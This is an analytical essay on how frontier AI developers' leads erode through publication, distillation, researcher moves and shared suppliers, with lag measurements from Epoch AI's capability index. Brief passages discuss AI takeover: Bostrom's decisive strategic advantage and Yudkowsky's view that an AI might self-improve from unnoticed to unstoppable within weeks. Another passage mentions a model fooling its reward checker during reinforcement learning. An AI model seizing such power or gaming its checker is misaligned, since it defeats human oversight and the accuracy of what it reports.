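# How Frontier AI Leads Erode: Researcher Moves, Publication, Distillation, Open Weights and Shared Suppliers

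## What an AI lead is and how it is measured

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies build such models, all using broadly the same method. They start with pre-training, in which a large neural network learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of text and code. Each error leads to small corrections in the network's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing text. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.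 OpenAI released the first in September 2024.

Every step needs compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Most of a developer's compute goes into experiments to find out what works, as Epoch AI noted in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks models, chips and spending across the industry.)

In late 2026, the two leading developers are OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. The other large American developers are Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models, while most of the Chinese companies have published weights that anyone can download.

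### Time, capability and resources

One AI developer's lead over another can fairly be described as a gap in time, capability or resources, and these can look very different for the same two companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking three months later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixteenth as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability, GPT-5 has 150 points and Kimi K2 Thinking has 146. OpenAI had already passed 146 with an earlier model, o3, in April 2025, so Moonshot was a little under seven months behind.

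Time is the most useful of these measures for studying how leads erode, because a month is the same unit in 2023 and 2026, while budgets and tests have changed greatly. Resources matter mainly as a predictor. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money pays for more experiments and bigger training runs, but the Moonshot example suggests that it adds fewer months of lead than one might guess.

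### Looking back and looking forward

Even a gap in time can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose that on 1 July the leader reaches 150 points and the follower reaches 140, a level the leader passed on 1 January. The follower's backward-looking lag is six months, the time the leader took to climb from 140 to 150. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, its forward-looking lag is twelve months, the time it will take to make the same climb. For a gap of $G$ points, the backward-looking lag is $G/r_L$ and the forward-looking lag is $G/r_F$, where $r_L$ is the leader's recent pace and $r_F$ is the follower's future pace, both in points a month. The two lags are equal only if the follower will cover the gap as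 fast as the leader did.

The forward-looking lag matters more for strategy, but nobody can observe it until it is over, and nearly all published lags are backward-looking. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, gives a clear example. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests on 20 January 2025. By January, the 4.3 months between them could be measured as a backward-looking lag, but in September they were a forward-looking lag that people could only guess at.

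### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. A single benchmark is a poor measure over several years, because good models soon score close to 100 percent and their scores no longer show which is better. The ECI combines many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

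As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50 percent. The slope governs how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, happen to have the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, moving from 140 to 150 ECI points lifts the expected score from 25 to 72 percent. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same move lifts it only from 39 to 59.

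A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, which works because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across the 17 benchmarks that Epoch compared.

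A lead in points can be converted to months by looking up the date on which the leader passed the follower's score, as with o3 above, or by dividing the lead by the pace of the frontier. If that pace increases, a lead that stays constant in points shrinks in months. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point lead equals six months. Non-reasoning models had improved at 6 points a year, and at that pace the same lead would have equaled fourteen months.

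### How close the field is

Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from the United States. In Epoch AI's comparison, which runs to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

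A later figure comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, because its score fell between those of two OpenAI models from February and March. The same analysis also projected that Chinese developers would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, 8.5 to 11 months after that date, depending on whose trend one extends. The forward-looking lag was therefore about twice the backward-looking one, much as in the invented example.

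A follower's lag looks smallest on the day it launches a strong model, then grows by a month every month until it releases a better one. By 3 September no Chinese model had overtaken Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's scores, and the lag had grown from about five months to between six and seven. The long-run average is therefore a better guide than any launch-day number. The scores are also noisy. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 is five points wide, or about four months of progress at the current pace, which is nearly as long as the lag itself.

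Among the closed developers, first place is less secure than it used to be. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, and that the second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The table below gives each main developer's best score up to mid-August 2026, from Epoch AI's data, and converts its gap to the top score into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
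|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
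| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were level for practical purposes, since the uncertainty around each score is several times the difference between them. Within three weeks the order had flipped. Epoch AI's *Models*, a running list of scores, listed OpenAI's 3 September release at 166 and Anthropic's 1 September release at 164. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a separate index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). The same two companies apparently still held the top two places in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best score by then was 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* entry, but Epoch had changed its statistical method in the meantime, so the new scores are not exactly comparable with the old.

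Below those two, the table mixes American and Chinese companies. Moonshot is level with Google and slightly ahead of xAI and Meta, so the "American lead" of summer 2026 was a lead held by two American companies. The table probably understates Google's position, because after February Epoch's data contain nothing larger from Google than its Flash models.

### What public scores miss

All of these figures depend on when a company lets outsiders use a model. Anthropic's own staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its April launch. The general public first got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, while the best public score on 24 February was 156. If the estimate is right, Anthropic was using a model about four months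 ahead of the public frontier at the trend rate of improvement, and no ranking showed it. This conclusion is uncertain because the estimate relies on converting from Anthropic's own variant of the index, and the version employees had in February may not have been the one Anthropic later described.

Followers also test their models before release, so withholding a model makes the lead look smaller only if the leader waits longer than the follower. The true lag equals the measured lag plus the leader's delay minus the follower's delay. If the leader holds a model for four months and the follower for one, a measured lag of five months means a true lag of eight. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American companies adds about a month. The direction of the error is fairly clear, but its size is not, because outsiders rarely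 learn either side's delay.

Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers sometimes tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more. *How far behind are open models?* put such models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions. Part of that difference may come from faulty hosting of the downloadable models, or from closed developers having seen some of the "private" questions. Still, most leading Chinese models have been downloadable, so the seven-month average is more likely to be too low than too high.

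### When a lead would be decisive

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case, in which a project's technological and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve complete domination of the world. Bostrom argues that whether a front-runner gains this advantage depends on how its head start compares with the length of the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will finish before the next one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and quite possibly none will ever gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

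No set number of months makes a lead decisive. Seven months separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.4 Pro, and a company that had only the equivalent of GPT-5 in March 2026 was behind but hardly powerless against its competitors. A seven-month lead would matter much more if AI systems were doing most of the research and progress were many times faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the speed-up developers get from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

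Bostrom took seriously the possibility that one project would pull so far ahead that nobody could catch it. So far, two companies have instead traded first place every few months, with most of their main rivals about half a year behind. This raises the questions of how the followers keep catching up and whether anything could stop them.

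## What passes between developers, and when it narrows a gap

Followers do plenty of their own research, but they also get a lot from other developers. A channel is any route by which knowledge or capability passes from one developer to another, such as a researcher who changes jobs or a model that anyone can download. A channel can carry four kinds of thing: written knowledge, tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down), capability built into a product, and the news that something is possible. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the technique behind OpenAI's o1, shows how much each would give a follower.

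Written knowledge can supply the algorithm. DeepSeek published one called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for a lot. An engineer who has read this can program it, and no longer has to search for an algorithm.

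The formula leaves out which problems to train on, how to stop the model from fooling the checker, and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observed that engineers across industry typically cannot find such specialised know-how in publications. They have to work it out themselves or ask other specialists, and those most likely to know often work for competitors.

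A follower that obtains a product can use it without understanding how it was made. If it has the weights of a reasoning model, it can run the model straight away. If it has only the outputs, it can train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Similarly, a developer that buys chips benefits from the chipmaker's know-how without learning how to make a chip.

News that a method works can help rivals catch up, even without the details. When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed little about the method beyond its use of reinforcement learning, but that was enough to show rivals which of many possible research directions would work. Several had reasoning models within months. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before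 announcing it, so the real delay between the two companies would have been longer.

Ho's other example, from biology, has better numbers. DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first it shared only a high-level outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that outline to build RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 percent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The ten-point gap is only a rough estimate of what the unpublished details were worth, because the academics also used about half as much compute.

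### How fast industrial secrets leaked before AI

For a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals found out what the firms were doing. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information on how a new product or process worked within about a year.

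Both figures are longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, even though a follower has to train a model as well as get the information. Either AI secrets leak faster than industrial secrets did in the 1980s, or followers can match a model without learning many of them, and both explanations are plausible.

A company that knows how a rival's product works may still need considerable time and money to copy it. Mansfield's review *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports on the imitation of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, the imitator spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had built up know-how on related products and no patent revealed it.

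*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a larger survey, which asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
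| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications or technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

A training method is closer to a process than to a product, since customers see the model but not how the developer made it. For processes, the managers rated hiring, publications and reverse engineering almost equally on average, so if a firm had blocked one of them, rivals would still have had others about as good. But ratings varied widely between industries. Hiring was rated 2.7 or less in the bottom fifth of industries and 5.0 or more in the top fifth. AI also differs from 1980s manufacturing in an important way, because a rival can use an AI product's output as raw material for a competing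 product.

The managers rated doing their own research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology. With AlphaFold 2, for example, the academics had to run their own experiments to turn an outline into a working system. Mansfield's review likewise says that research lets a firm see and respond to what others are doing. But it was expensive and slow. Levin and colleagues asked about duplicating a major new process that had no patent. In 104 of 127 industries, the typical answer was that this would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research, up to the full amount. In 84 of 129 industries, the typical time was one to three years.

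*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* later used citations to time the spread of ideas through the American economy. It found that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Firms publish their science more readily than their technology, which probably explains much of the difference. A rival can start using an idea long before citing it, so these lags are better for comparing science with technology than for estimating how quickly either leaks.

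### Who gains more

All this research concerns spillovers, the benefits that firms get from another firm's research without paying for it. According to Ho, a spillover channel narrows the gap between leader and follower only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

One can write this as a ratio. Let $C$ be a developer's compute and $E$ its efficiency, meaning how much capability it gets from each unit of compute. The leader's advantage is then

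$$\frac{C_L E_L}{C_F E_F}$$

where $L$ stands for the leader and $F$ for the follower. If the leader has ten times the compute and the two are equally efficient, the ratio is ten. A new technique that doubles both efficiencies leaves it at ten, and one that doubles only the follower's brings it down to five.

Taken alone, anything that passes from leader to follower narrows the gap, because the follower gains from it and the leader already has it. The gap may not narrow when both sides get the same thing, such as a published paper or a better chip, or when knowledge also flows from the follower to the leader.

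Ho starts from the ten-fold figure, which comes from comparing Anthropic's 2025 compute spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai. Ho considers three ways a developer with so much less compute might make up the difference.

A follower could also out-invent the leader, which is the only one of the three ways to close the gap that could put it ahead. Scarce compute pushes researchers toward efficiency, and a developer with small training runs can more easily risk an unusual design. But testing ideas also takes compute, and richer developers can run more tests and pay more for talent. By Ho's figures, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions also bring larger gains at larger scale, such as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which came from Google. Ho therefore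 thinks invention favours the leader, if anyone.

A follower could copy the leader's techniques through gossip, new hires or reconstruction from public hints. Ho accepts that this happens but doubts that it is worth a factor of ten. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. Ho also cites an estimate from the economics of innovation that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. Ho concedes that market value is a poor proxy for model capability, so the estimate supports only the claim that spillovers are real and limited.

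A trailing developer could also train on the leader's outputs. Ho considers this the most promising of the three options, though the gain would probably still be less than tenfold.

Ho concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute probably cannot catch up, without ruling it out. This is consistent with the record, because a follower can stay seven months behind with only enough help each year to offset the leader's bigger budget. Ho suspects that the lag has held roughly steady because the compute gap has too.

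### What followers spend on experiments

If followers could copy what works, they should be able to skip most of the experiments and put their compute into the final training runs that produce the models they release. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which allowed a first check of this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of each company's final runs and divided it by the company's total spending on research compute.

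OpenAI spent about $5 billion on model development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final training runs. Over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, the share was 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax seems to skip some exploratory work, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding training runs for Hailuo, MiniMax's video model, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. That figure is too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right given that it covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

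Ho takes the same data as a sign that followers still have to pay for experiments despite spillovers. That is right, but the share of compute spending that goes to experiments is a poor measure of how much exploring a follower has avoided in absolute terms. Leaving out final runs, OpenAI spent roughly 40 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. A follower that borrowed most of its ideas and tested them in small experiments before a small training run could have the same share as OpenAI. And if the managers in the 1987 survey were right that companies learn about a rival's technology mainly through their own research, some of those experiments were part of copying.

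### When the follower has the better idea

DeepSeek is the obvious test of Ho's condition in the other direction. Besides GRPO, it published multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and any leader could read about both.

Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute finds a technique that doubles its efficiency. While the technique is secret, the leader's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. Once the follower publishes and the leader adopts it, the advantage returns to tenfold. If the technique works better at large scale, as the Transformer does, the advantage ends up above tenfold, leaving the follower worse off than before. Catching up is therefore not a good reason for a follower to publish, though attracting researchers and customers might be.

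It is unclear how much of this happened with DeepSeek's techniques, because the closed developers say little about their training methods. Ho notes that large developers still follow the academic literature, and has heard an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. The case shows that a follower's openness can offset its gains, but nobody outside the leading companies can say by how much.

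### The 2008 debate about going it alone

Years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single AI project could race ahead of everyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

On 16 November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in an industry pulls ahead of the others. Several of them spread gains between competitors. The more that competitors can find out about each other's efforts, Hanson wrote, "the more the best will be copied". Shared standards help them understand what leaks, and firms that buy inputs from one another share in the winner's gains. Other factors widen the lead, including unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices.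 Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great innovations mainly because information leaked more easily by then, and expected AI to follow that pattern. On 6 December Hanson added that loners "who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups" that pool their improvements.

Yudkowsky's main argument, posted on 3 December, was that AI systems had too little in common to share what they learned. Two AIs that saw the same apple would each form their own internal concept of it, so each would find it easier to learn from raw data than to import what the other had learned. He also argued that improvements to an AI's own code would "definitely stay put, not spread" if projects stayed as different from one another as they were in 2008. He expected projects to share some data and many of them to adopt a few general algorithms, but thought this would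 transfer too little to keep them level.

Hanson's view of sharing between AI projects has held up better than Yudkowsky's so far. Nearly all projects have converged on Transformers, and distillation lets one model learn from another's ordinary text without any access to its internal concepts. Yudkowsky was closer on how AI would learn. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence, and put more hope in Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts. Pre-training is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture, and most leading developers repeat it on their own huge collections of text.

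Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed, and that question is still open. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from unnoticed to unstoppable in a few weeks, mostly by improving itself. Every transfer described above took longer, except possibly Anthropic's rumoured two-week copy of o1, and even that copied only the technique, so Anthropic would still have had to train a model.

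## Researchers who change employers

OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed rivals a research direction but gave few details. Anyone who had worked on the model could have supplied many of those details, and AI researchers often change jobs.

### What a researcher knows that a paper leaves out

Researchers remember what failed as well as what worked, and because papers mostly describe what worked, that knowledge can save a new employer a lot of compute. Suppose a developer has twenty ideas for improving its training method and needs 2 percent of its annual compute to test each one. A recruit who has seen fifteen of them fail saves the developer 30 percent of the year's compute. In practice the saving would be smaller, because an idea that failed with one company's data and code may work with another's.

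A recruit also knows which settings work at full size, including the learning rate, which controls how far each error shifts the network's weights. A value that suits a small model can ruin a large one partway through training, and a months-long run is too expensive to repeat twenty times to find a better value. The recruit knows the old employer's plans too, such as which research directions get most of the compute and which the company has dropped. Even a recruit who never repeats a confidential detail will find this hard to ignore when choosing what to work on.

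Axios' *AI lab musical chairs* (2026) reports that the most sought-after researchers have good judgment about which ideas to pursue and can persuade other sought-after scientists to join them.

However, a recruit's inside knowledge goes out of date, and they gain no more of it after leaving the old job. Ho estimates that training a model takes perhaps three months, so even a follower that hired someone with perfect recall would still be some months behind. To catch up, the follower needs its recruits to keep having good ideas.

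### Learning by hiring

Economists call this kind of transfer "learning by hiring" and have mostly measured it with patents. A patent names its inventors and cites earlier patents, so they can follow an engineer to a new company and see whether that company starts building on the engineer's earlier work.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. An AI developer that hires from a close competitor usually doesn't meet the last two conditions. Both companies build language models, so the new colleagues already know much of what the recruit knows.

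*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) estimated how much hiring an inventor increases a firm's use of that inventor's earlier work. The study paired each patent that an inventor had filed before changing firms with a control patent from the same year and technical field, and compared how often the hiring firm cited the two before and after the move. The citations from before the move matter because firms tend to hire people whose work they already use. After the move, the hiring firm's citations of each earlier patent rose from an average of 0.014 a year to 0.040, an increase of 202 percent relative to the controls.

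Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing themselves. Inventors other than the recruit and the recruit's collaborators accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues absorbed the knowledge, but it stayed high for years. A firm that hires a researcher therefore seems to gain the use of that person's knowledge much faster than its other employees learn it, and could lose much of it if the researcher leaves. This also gives the recruit bargaining power, which may help explain what AI companies pay researchers.

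The estimate could be too high, because firms may hire in fields they were about to enter anyway. Patents are also a poor guide to failed experiments and training settings, which firms don't patent.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used job histories rather than patents to trace AI workers' moves between American firms from 2010 to 2023. They found that public companies were more productive if they hired from firms where AI workers made up a larger share of the staff. Relative to the small number of AI workers, the effect was two to three times as large as earlier studies had found for ordinary IT staff. Nearly all the benefit came from firms that experimented a lot or had flat hierarchies.

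The result on hierarchies is shaky. Wang and colleagues measured a firm's flatness by dividing its number of employees by its number of management levels. Because the number of levels could not exceed twelve, very large firms tend to count as flat, and the study may have found only that companies benefit from hiring from large firms. In addition, most companies in the sample use AI but don't build frontier models.

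### Who hires from whom

The best recent figures on AI companies come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

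These ratios partly reflect growth. Since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year, OpenAI's by 97 percent and DeepMind's by 27 percent. Presumably many of the new people came from universities and knew no rival's secrets. Where leavers go matters more for the spread of know-how. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 60 percent went to three direct competitors: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

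Some of the researchers who left were very senior. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models and co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, left for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team from the start-up Character.ai. In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and the AlphaFold researchers Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. In Singh and Agrawal's data, recruits and their collaborators did most of the work that built on the recruits' earlier ideas. If the same holds here, a group that moves together should carry over more than the same number of strangers would.

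In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left the company along with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and the four founded a start-up called Discovery Loop. On the same afternoon Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, announced that he would hand over day-to-day control of the laboratory.

Current and former employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures that included rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the race, and the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic stock before those companies went public. Zeki also suspects that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing made it less attractive to researchers. If so, the rules that limited what rivals could learn from DeepMind's papers also contributed to the loss of its researchers.

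In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 535 million employment records from 58 countries and found that AI hiring became more concentrated. The top tenth of firms by hiring took 55.8 percent of AI workers moving between firms in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. Past hiring also made future hiring easier. In the United States, their estimates imply that a firm with twice as many past AI hires as another would get about 2.06 times as many new ones.

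Yet the firms at the centre of this network kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked firms by PageRank, which scores a firm highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring firms. Among the top tenth of American firms, 72.6 percent kept their place in the AI ranking from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 percent in the ranking for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, only 32 percent kept their place in the AI ranking.

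The study is weak evidence about frontier developers because its data end in 2022, before most of the competition described here, and cover AI jobs at every sort of company. Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American firms in 2022. Still, DeepMind's decline since 2023 fits the study's picture of a field where a few firms do most of the hiring but can lose that position.

### Companies founded by leavers

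Researchers can also take their knowledge to a company of their own. The table shows how far five such companies have got.

| Company | Founders' old employer | Start | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2021 | Ahead of OpenAI and Google on important programming tests by June 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | 2024 | No model released by January 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | 2024 | First model, Beam, announced in October 2026 |
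| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | 2025 | Released Inkling 2 Mini, a small downloadable model, in November 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | 2026 | Raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round |

Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI, is the one clear success, and it changed the industry. Its founders reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's newest models beat the best from OpenAI and Google on key software engineering benchmarks. So its founders took at most about four years to build a company that could outdo their old employer in an important area.

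None of the later companies has come close to the frontier so far. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, hired about 20 people from OpenAI before announcing Thinking Machines in February 2025, and raised about $2 billion that July. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the company had one product, a tool for fine-tuning other developers' models. In November, Artificial Analysis gave the company's Inkling 2 Mini 20 points on its index and noted how much the model could do for its size, but a model can do well for its size without competing at the frontier.

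Reflection announced Beam about two years after the company was founded. Beam was weaker than a downloadable model that Meta released the same week. That model was behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*.

Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge, because its founder Ilya Sutskever had said the company might release nothing until it made a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful models safer. The others seem to have lacked chips and staff more than know-how. Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month for computing power starting in July 2026, and Kahn and Goldman thought a lack of computing power might be one reason people were leaving Thinking Machines. Anthropic's founders started when frontier training was far cheaper, so their success may be hard to repeat.

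### Meta's hiring spree

Meta needed know-how and had plenty of money to spend on it. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, had disappointed. That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival companies packages reportedly worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

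Muse Spark, the unit's first model, came out on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale AI deal. Meta had once used special versions of Llama 4 to raise its published benchmark scores, so independent tests were important. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the new model 52 points, compared with 18 for the stronger Llama 4 model, and ranked it behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

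Meta kept improving, and by October it had gone from well behind the leaders to close to first place in sixteen months. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) ranked a preview version of that model behind only two of Anthropic's. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra a day later. On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder. Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that Wang described it as competitive with the best models in the world. Lambert read the traditional benchmarks as showing that the new models trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and were similar to GPT-6 Astra.

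Meta changed several other things at the same time, so the recruits don't deserve all the credit for these gains. It committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure and trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data center that draws about a gigawatt of power. Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model. By 2026 every major developer knew how to build one, so part of the jump from 18 to 52 came from a technique that Meta could have learned without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

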